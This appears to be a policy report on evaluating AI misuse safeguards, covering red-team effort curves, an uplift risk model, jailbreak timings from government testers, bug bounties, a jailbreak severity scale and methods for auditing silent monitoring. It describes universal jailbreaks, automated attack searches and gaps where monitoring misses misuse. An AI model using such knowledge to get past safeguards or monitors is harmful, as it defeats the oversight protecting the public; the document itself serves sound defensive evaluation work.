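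OpenAI supported its claim by linking to news reports of two cases, one of cyberstalking in Florida and one involving a farmer in Brazil. The farmer is accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

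In the Brazilian case, a referral may well have saved a child's life, and the case shows that the process can lead to police action within weeks. But it can't be one of the 200, because the authorities released the man on 13 August after holding him for 54 days, which puts his arrest around 20 June, before the third quarter began. Even a case from the third quarter would show only that referrals sometimes lead to arrests. To apply the removal test, OpenAI would need to know what would have happened without the referral, including whether a relative or the police would have noticed the danger anyway.

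OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised that the reports will cover how effective its safeguards are and include anonymised examples and relevant data. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures, such as referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

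The most useful additions would be how often police judged a referred threat credible, how often they already knew about the person, and how often a referral led them to someone harmless. OpenAI won't always be able to find this out, because police don't have to report back. It could more easily count the known attackers who used ChatGPT but were never referred to police. A count of referrals omits these cases, including Van Rootselaar's.

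## Measuring how much effort safeguards cost a misuser

Developers can estimate how hard it is to misuse their models by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards and recording how long it takes them. Anyone planning harm has limited time, so time spent getting past safeguards leaves less for the plan itself. Counts of bans and police referrals show how often a developer acts, but not how hard its models are to misuse.

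Seven hours of work might put off someone mildly curious about writing malware, but not a gang that expects to earn millions from it. So besides the number of hours, a developer needs to estimate how many people will try, how long they will keep going, and how much the model's help would improve their chances.

### The AI Security Institute's five principles

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published five principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. They form a series of steps for the developer:

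1. State what the safeguards have to achieve. If a company's policy forbids people to carry out cyberattacks with its model, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The company should also state which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest effective over time.
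3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on fixed sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after the release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

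The final decision is the hardest because the principles don't set a pass mark. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified the same gap in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote that red teams can measure how difficult it is to get dangerous help from a model, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, introduces one possible method.

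### From red-team hours to a curve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The example concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes an "attempt" by working on a plan for large-scale harm for more than two weeks.

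The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that a misuser would need answered. Members of a red team then try to get the answers, using any wording and as many conversations as they like. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how many of their requests had been fulfilled after each hour of work.

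The pattern of a red-teamer's successes over time matters as well as the total. Suppose one red-teamer gets nothing for ten hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets 40 requests answered in the next two. Another needs a new trick for every request and gets one answered an hour. After ten hours the second has 10 answers and the first has none, but after twelve the first has 40 and the second has 12. The developer could force the first to start again by fixing one flaw, but a single fix would barely slow the second.

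Clymer and colleagues deliberately give the red team several advantages over a real misuser. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, although a real project would need the answers in a certain order. They learn the score of each answer they submit, and they can search the internet and black markets for existing jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues recommend similar advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser classifier thresholds, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than a red team.

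One of these advantages could distort the results. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon, but a novice in a laboratory can use only a few answers a day, and the developer may fix the flaw before the novice has finished. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours once the model is released. During testing, it also updates them whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests.

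The red team also has to want to succeed. The developer in the example pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for results, and pays bounty hunters only for requests they fulfil. It replaces contractors who do much worse than the others. It also doesn't hire anyone with shares in the company, because they might prefer to see the model released.

The developer tests bans separately, because repeatedly banning its red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a red-teamer fulfils 40 requests in 60 hours but would have lost five accounts, and each takes 12 hours to replace,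 the total is 120 hours.

Invisible monitoring adds to the measured effort only when a flag leads to a ban, because a silent flag doesn't slow the misuser down. Treating every ban as only a delay probably understates the value of monitoring, since some people will give up after a ban and a report to the police could end a project.

### From the curve to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues put these results into a model of uplift, the extra harm expected because an AI system is available. They calculate the yearly risk as

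risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people spend each amount of time.

The developer needs three versions of *p*. *N*(*t*) is the chance of success with no AI, *A*(*t*) is the chance with an unguarded model, and *S*(*t*) is the chance with the safeguarded model. The uplift is the risk calculated with *S* minus the risk calculated with *N*. The paper's equation 2, which gives the risk without AI, appears to have the wrong subscript, because it uses the unguarded model's curve instead of the no-AI curve. With the unguarded model's curve, the uplift would be negative whenever the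 safeguards helped at all.

Experts estimate *N*, and they estimate *A* with the help of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. The developer gets *S* by shifting *A* to allow for the time people spend evading safeguards:

*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *A*(*r*/*Q*)

In this equation, *r* is the number of requests the model has fulfilled for the person, *Q* is how many an unguarded model would fulfil for them per week, and *E*(*r*) is the total time they have spent on evasion. If *Q* is ten, someone who needs 40 answers would get them from an unguarded model in four weeks. If evading the safeguards adds eight weeks, their chance of success after 12 weeks equals the chance they would have had after four with an unguarded model.

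The table gives a complete invented example. It assumes that evasion takes eight weeks for the first 40 requests but only 18 weeks for 120, because people get better at it.

| Time invested | Share of people | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 weeks | 20% | 2% | 12% | 5% |
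| Weighted average | | 0.55% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Yearly risk from ten attempts | | 0.055*D* | 0.44*D* | 0.13*D* |

The average without AI, for instance, is 0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.55%, so ten attempts a year give an expected damage of 0.055*D*.

The unguarded model adds 0.385*D* to the risk and the safeguarded one adds 0.075*D*, so the safeguards remove about 81% of the uplift. They stop people who would spend only four weeks, because evading the safeguards leaves them little more than one week for useful work. The most persistent fifth of misusers account for more than three quarters of the remaining risk.

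Removing 81% of the uplift may not be enough. If a successful attempt would kill 1,000 people on average, the remaining uplift of 0.075*D* is 75 expected deaths a year. The safety case depends on whether that number is below the developer's threshold.

The shift equation can also overstate how well safeguards work. If evasion takes long enough, *S* falls below *N*, which would mean that the model makes its users less likely to succeed than people without AI. Some misusers might waste their time this way, but others would notice and go back to books and search engines. A cautious developer should therefore set *S* equal to *N* whenever the equation gives a lower value.

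A developer also shouldn't replace the red-teamers' separate curves with one average. Suppose half of all misusers need 16 weeks of evasion for 40 requests and the other half know a method that takes no time, so the average is eight weeks. Among people who invest 12 weeks, those who know the method have the full unguarded 5% chance of success. Even if everyone else fails, the group's chance is 2.5%, not the 1% that the average implies. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the whole distribution of evasion times.

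### When everyone can use the same jailbreak

So far, each person in the example has had to find their own way past the safeguards. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, *E* drops to almost nothing for everybody at once. In the worst case, the safeguarded model then becomes as useful to misusers as the unguarded one, which raises the yearly risk from 0.13*D* to 0.44*D* and makes the uplift about five times as large.

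The extra harm from a published jailbreak is delayed because people still need weeks to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with attempts that start at random times. In the simulation, people who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold.

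The hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but their simulation suggests it would be fast enough for a slow project of this kind. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a developer can restrict access quickly.

In the invented example, the yearly risk depends on how quickly the developer fixes the jailbreak. If the jailbreak works for one month of the year, the risk is about 0.156*D*, and the uplift is about a third higher than normal. If it works for six months, the risk is 0.285*D*, and the uplift is roughly three times normal. These rough figures count the full unguarded risk from the first day, so they overstate the harm from a jailbreak that the developer fixes quickly.

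The safety case combines all this into one argument, and its conclusion fails if any part does. The developer has to show that novices following the path it studied are the only people who could use the model to push the risk above the threshold, that its tests overestimate the risk, if anything, and that its forecast for the coming month stays below the threshold. It also has to commit to keeping the safeguards in place, testing them for as long as the model is on the market, and acting before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

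### How long experts have needed

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model, and more than seven hours on the second. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the second model took roughly 40 times as much effort to jailbreak.

The improvement is real, but the ratio partly reflects how much work other people had already done. The expert used a publicly known attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. If they had published the new attack, the next person might also have needed only ten minutes. Expert hours are therefore a better measure of the effort needed to discover a jailbreak than of the effort needed to use one.

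Some models and subjects have much weaker protection than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's safeguards team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, jailbreak times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

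At the time of the trends report, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Its staff expected a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but they didn't measure how much longer. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

More recent results for cybersecurity are less encouraging. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

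Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer. Without that figure, a developer can't use "within hours" directly as a misuser's evasion time in the uplift model.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after OpenAI improved them, it never succeeded. This result applies only to that attack, and the Institute's results show that others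 existed.

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, this search would cost $1.4 million, far more than Clymer's novice could afford. But the automated attack that UK AISI developed against the best-defended systems suggests that attackers may soon need much less money. Anthropic also reports that government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Such tools replace a person's time with computing, so evaluators should report both the money and the hours an attack requires.

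In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average with Astra and two or three with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some attacks work almost every time, so a refusal rate can't replace a curve showing how success changes with effort.

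The Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly declined in September 2026, although it gave access to similar US organisations. Outsiders can still test public models, but without the inside view that made the GPT-5.6 tests so productive.

### Fable 5 and the meaning of an empty bounty

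In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report a weakness. A wider range of people then test the safeguard, using a wider range of methods, and the company pays little if they find nothing. A reward for jailbreaks has to compete with what the finder could get for them elsewhere. The developer Clymer describes also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to a level that a novice might pay.

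Participants in a bounty spent about 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and other organisations also spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. On 30 June, three weeks after launch, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. This result is much better than UK AISI's record on earlier systems would suggest, but UK AISI's finding here comes from Anthropic's account.

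If people find universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without a discovery is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one discovery every 330 hours or so. At that rate, if 500 people each searched for ten hours a week after the release, they would spend 5,000 hours a week and find about 15 universal jailbreaks. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show that.

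The total also doesn't show how the participants divided the time. If 100 people each spend ten hours, none of them will find an attack that takes one person 50 hours to develop. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting some red-teamers work for months, which would give a better idea of what a patient attacker could do.

Another test of Fable 5 led to a less positive conclusion. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts to get Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to help with 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested frontier models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

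This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because a campaign can succeed many separate times across ten categories without finding one jailbreak that works for nearly everything in the most heavily protected areas. When a researcher claimed a jailbreak after launch, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that its classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. It also said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

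In July, Anthropic opened another programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. A continuous programme suits the uplift model better than a single test before launch, because the developer can update its estimate when somebody finds an attack that takes less effort. But the developer learns only about jailbreaks that people choose to report, and someone who wants to use one has a good reason to keep it secret.

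### Anthropic's scale of jailbreak severity

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that were probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It classes the Amazon researchers' method, which led to the June export controls, as minor. It argued afterwards that governments and companies need a common way to judge severity.

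Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic published in July 2026 after working on it with partner companies, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools they already have?
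- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

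Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. The same output today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By this standard, the Amazon method would probably score at or near zero for capability gain, since less capable models found the same flaws. That seems reasonable, though Anthropic has an interest in a scale on which such reports rate as minor. A developer could also be wrong about what other tools can do, so outsiders need to check the comparison.

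The four questions correspond roughly to parts of the uplift model. Capability gain corresponds to the gap between success with and without the AI model, and breadth to how many of a project's requests the jailbreak covers. The other two affect the time people spend on evasion. The scale doesn't include an estimate of how many people will make an attempt, so a company can use it to decide which report to handle first, but not to estimate the total risk.

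Biology has no equivalent standard yet. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. It also recommends separate results for each major version of a service, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

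### Where the estimate can go wrong

Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The table shows how changing some assumptions affects the invented example.

| Change | Uplift with safeguards | Share of unguarded uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075*D* | 81% |
| People are less persistent (70%, 20% and 10% invest 4, 12 and 30 weeks) | 0.04*D* | 85% |
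| People are more persistent (30%, 30% and 40%) | 0.135*D* | 76% |
| The availability of AI raises attempts from 10 to 15 a year | 0.14*D* | 77% |
| A fifth of attempts follow a route that the safeguards don't cover | 0.137*D* | 64% |
| A shared universal jailbreak works for six months | 0.23*D* | 40% |

Guesses about how persistent misusers are hardly affect the percentage of uplift that safeguards remove, but they change the uplift itself more than threefold. The damage per success cancels out of the percentage. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that its safeguards remove most of the uplift and still have little idea whether the rest is below its threshold. Experts have almost no data on how many people attempt large-scale harm each year, and if their guess is ten times too low, the estimated risk will be ten times too low as well.

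The model also assumes that the number of attempts is the same with and without AI. A capable assistant might encourage people who would never have tried alone, and a published jailbreak might attract more. Safeguards could reduce the number by deterring people, but the model includes this effect only for people who run out of time.

The test requests have to represent what misusers will ask. This is easier for a single well-studied path, such as making a particular known weapon, than for cybercrime, which takes many forms. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially harmless, because people who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. Test sets can still leave out whole kinds of request, such as the toxin redesigns that mostly got past Anthropic's biology classifier.

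Red-teamers need to be at least as good at evasion as the people they stand in for. Experts with inside access are probably better at it than a typical novice, which makes the estimate cautious. But the public includes some very skilled people, and a novice can use their work. The example also leaves out organised groups with expertise and large budgets. A developer that worries about them needs a separate safety case, with different curves for success and willingness to invest time.

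If a developer picks the worst plausible value for every assumption, the final estimate may be so high that it leads to false alarms and needless restrictions on honest users. Clymer and colleagues leave it to future research to find a way of making reliable estimates with less caution.

The method works worst for harms that need only a few requests. If a misuser needs three answers and each takes seven hours of evasion, the safeguards add 21 hours of work, which is a small delay for someone willing to spend four weeks. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks are different because they need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". That holds if one failure ruins the whole attack, since a 90% chance of success at each of 100 steps gives about a 0.003% chance of completing them all. But if the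 attacker can repeat a failed step, they need about 111 tries on average to complete all 100.

Developers also have no time to respond when misuse can be carried out quickly. A one-month deadline for fixing a jailbreak may be short enough when a novice needs several months of laboratory work to cause harm, but it offers no protection against someone who can finish in an afternoon.

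## Auditing monitoring while it operates

Anyone with an account can test a model's refusals by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers. This doesn't work for silent monitoring, because the tester gets the same answer whether or not the monitoring system has flagged the conversation. An auditor needs the company's internal records to learn whether the system flagged a conversation and whether anyone read the flag.

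Even a company's internal records identify only the misusers it caught, because the ones it missed look like ordinary customers in its logs. Inside access still helps auditors a great deal. In 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR used deep access to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found gaps in coverage.

### Estimating the misuse that nobody flagged

An auditor can plant known cases of misuse in live traffic and count how many the company catches. If it catches 150 of 200, its estimated recall is 75%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

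1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take 800 cases. If the auditor divides the 200 cases among ten kinds of misuse, the margin for each kind is about 19 points, which is too wide to show much about any of them.

To test account-level monitoring, the auditor has to plant whole accounts, use them for ordinary work and spread the harmful requests over days or weeks. With thirty harmful requests per account, 200 accounts would need 6,000 requests. Some accounts should split one project, to test whether the company links them. Reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are planted, because they might take more care with those. But someone outside the review team needs a sealed list of the planted accounts, because the company might otherwise report the auditor to the police.

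The 6-point margin accounts only for chance, not for kinds of misuse the auditor failed to imagine. An auditor who planted only cases of novices asking about known weapons would have reported good recall for Anthropic's biology classifier and missed the toxin redesigns that mostly got past it. The auditor also has to write new cases for each round, because a classifier trained on the old ones will detect them better than it detects real misuse.

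Reviewers can look for unexpected kinds of misuse by reading random conversations that no system flagged. This works well for common misuse. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 is part of a scam, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten. But if reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which means that about 10,000 of every 10 million unflagged conversations could be harmful.

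Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million conversations scored in that range, and reviewers read 2,000 of them and find ten harmful ones. The company is then missing about 500 in that group, probably between 240 and 920. If the reviewers read another 2,000 from the remaining 9.9 million and find none, there could still be almost 15,000 harmful conversations there. The company would then know roughly how much more it would catch with a lower threshold, but not the total number of harmful conversations.

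The overlap between two detectors gives another estimate. Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose one detector finds 80 confirmed cases of misuse, another finds 50, and 40 cases appear on both lists. The first detector found 40 of the second one's 50 cases, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all cases, its own 80 cases imply a total of

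80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

The two detectors found 90 different cases between them, so about ten escaped both.

This estimate is too low if the detectors share blind spots. Suppose there are another 60 cases in a language that neither detector handles well. Neither finds any of them, so the estimate stays at 100 although the true total is 160. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors look for different things. A detector for fraud and a detector for hacking will rarely flag the same case, so the formula gives a large total even if they miss very little. Reviewers also have to confirm the cases before calculating the estimate. If ten cases on each list were false alarms that the other detector didn't share, removing them would lower the estimate from 100 to 70.

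The best second detector works quite differently from the first, such as reports from victims, the police or outside researchers. If a company learns of 40 confirmed cases from these sources in a year, and its own systems had already flagged 24 of them, its recall on such cases is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. But victims are much more likely to notice a theft than an unfinished weapons project, so this figure mostly describes misuse that has already done visible harm.

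Planted cases are probably the best regular measure, because a company can repeat them every few months and follow each one from the first request to the final decision. Random samples and overlap are more useful for finding what the planted cases left out.

### Seven figures worth reporting

The easiest numbers to publish are totals, which mostly grow with the number of users. A short set of operating measures would show much more about whether the monitoring works.

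| Visible figure | Measure that should replace it | What the new measure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals issued | Recall on seeded (planted) cases | How much known misuse the company catches |
| Conversations flagged | Precision after review | How many flags were real misuse |
| A statement that the company monitors use | Share of traffic covered | Which products and customers it leaves out |
| Referrals to the police | Time from first harmful request to action | Whether the company acted early enough |
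| Size of the review team | Share of flags reviewed | Whether the team keeps up |
| Accounts banned | Return rate after bans | Whether bans keep people out |
| Appeals received | Successful appeals | How often the company admits a mistake |

Several of these multiply together. If monitoring covers 90% of traffic, flags 75% of the misuse in that traffic, and reviewers read 80% of the flags, the company can act on at most 54% of misuse (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8), even though it could truthfully advertise 90% coverage.

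Even the 54% figure holds only if misuse is spread evenly, and people who know about a gap in coverage will move their misuse there. A company should therefore report coverage separately for each product. Traffic whose records only the customer holds should have its own line, because the company's staff can't review it.

Auditors should measure the time to action from the first harmful request. If they measure from the flag, a system that takes six weeks to notice a misuser and another hour to ban them looks fast. They should record planted cases that the company never catches as "never" rather than drop them from the average. The speed needed depends on the harm. A response within a day might stop a novice's biology project, but it would come too late for an attack like one Anthropic has described, in which criminals took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

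A count of 10,000 banned accounts could represent 10,000 people or 500 people with twenty accounts each. The return rate can show which, but only if the company recognises people when they come back. A company that never recognises anyone would report a return rate of zero. An auditor can test whether the company recognises returning users by letting it ban some planted accounts, then coming back under new identities.

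Successful appeals also reveal only some wrongful bans, so re-examining a random sample of bans would give a better estimate of the total. If 20 of 1,000 sampled bans were wrong, that would suggest about 228,000 wrongful bans among the 11.4 million Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, far more than the 42,000 it reversed.

A company can improve almost any one of these figures by making another worse. For example, raising the classifier's threshold leaves fewer, more obvious flags, which increases precision and the share of flags reviewed but lowers recall. Requiring the company to report all seven figures for the same period makes them much harder to manipulate.

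### What outsiders can require or see

No current law or agreement obliges a company to report these seven figures, but several give outsiders part of the picture.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary tool that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to testing whether their safety measures work, including under attack. They must consider whether each measure works as planned, whether people have already got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified.

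The tests in the code mainly measure how safeguards affect the model's answers. After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code doesn't list monitoring logs or review queues in what they receive, so an evaluator could discover a jailbreak without learning whether anyone at the company noticed them using it.

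The code's incident reports may contain more information about monitoring. When a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has two to 15 days to make a first report to the EU's AI Office, depending on the kind of harm. It also has to analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed. Together, these reports could provide the independent list of cases that the overlap method needs, at least for misuse serious enough to report.

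California's SB 53 is binding, but it mostly requires documentation. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their approach to using third parties to assess whether their safeguards work, but the law doesn't specify how much outside testing that approach must include.

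An earlier draft would have gone further by requiring annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. They might still have missed weak monitoring, because a company can keep a promise to review flags within 30 days and yet be far too slow.

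SB 53 makes published claims more credible because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company claimed 75% recall on weapons-related misuse while its own tests showed 40%, it could be breaking the law. Companies can avoid that risk by not publishing a recall figure.

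The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the misuse that companies monitor. A single incident has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon can qualify, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs the model step by step seems to fall outside that part of the definition. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Starting in January 2027, the state will produce anonymised yearly summaries, which will include little about fraud or ordinary hacking.

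The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tests whether safeguards work by trying to get past them. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a short template that developers can use to make their own assessments more consistent. AISI's testers had an inside view of GPT-5.6's safety monitor. This is much closer than ordinary access to what an audit of monitoring needs, but developers can refuse to give it. AISI's published results mostly concern jailbreaks, so they don't show how quickly a company reviews flags or how often banned users return.

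In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for risks including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a board committee oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

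An auditor could test whether the controls are working, but the deadlines so far concern only preparation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and until they report, the public will know only that the companies have hired them.

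It's also unclear how closely these auditors will look at misuse by customers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that emphasises the alignment of models and keeping them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could follow that wording and examine only what models do on their own. The accord's broader text also allows audits of customer misuse, so the scope will depend largely on the contract each company writes. Microsoft, which runs its own abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure, isn't among the six signatories.

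### Who chooses the auditor

The accord's companies will hire their own auditors. Planting 200 accounts and reading thousands of conversations costs far more than checking that a company has a written policy. If both kinds of audit let a company call itself "independently audited", it has good reason to buy the cheaper one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor from the firm A-LIGN calls for rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. A-LIGN would benefit from such rules, but the problem its auditor describes is real.

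The most important rule would probably be that the auditor, not the company, designs the planted cases and draws the random samples. A company that picks the conversations can make almost any system look good, even if the auditor is honest. The auditor should also disclose what the audit covered, own no shares in the company, and have a contract that the company can't end because of a bad result.

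The EU code (Samwald et al.) already gives outside evaluators some of these protections. It bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The same protections would suit auditors of monitoring, with longer delays allowed where publication would expose a weakness that the company hasn't fixed.

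A government institute has less financial reason to please the company, but it may lack the power to demand access. A legal right to inspect would matter most at the companies least willing to grant access. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that includes independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

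### Protecting users during an audit

Planted cases are the most private method because no real customer wrote them. Random samples are the least private, since nearly everyone whose conversation a reviewer reads will have done nothing wrong. Reading 4,000 of 10 million conversations exposes only 0.04% of them, but some of those 4,000 will contain medical details or business secrets.

A company can reduce the harm to privacy by removing names before review, keeping the text on its own systems and giving the auditor only the labels and totals. The auditor then needs a way to check the labels, for example by reading a small random sample of the conversations on the company's premises, with access logged as it is for employees. An AI model could do the first reading so that people see fewer harmless conversations, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier.

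Deletion also makes monitoring harder to audit. If a company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can sample only those from the last month. The company could set aside a small random sample each week and keep it until the auditor has finished. Because those conversations would be kept longer, the company should tell users in advance. Where customers hold the data themselves, the auditor would also need their permission, and the customers who refuse may be the ones most worth checking.

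### How much to publish

Misusers can read audit reports. If a company published recall of 85% for fraud and 20% for toxin design, they would learn which projects were safer to attempt. A detailed list of products without monitoring would be even more useful to them. If the company also published the exact delay before a ban, they would know how long they had to finish.

A company with poor monitoring has the strongest security and commercial reasons to hide its results, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason is behind the secrecy. A sensible compromise is for the company to give the regulator and the auditor everything, and to publish overall figures detailed enough to compare one period with the next. It could publish specific gaps after closing them. Thresholds, planted cases and results for the weakest categories should stay confidential for longer.

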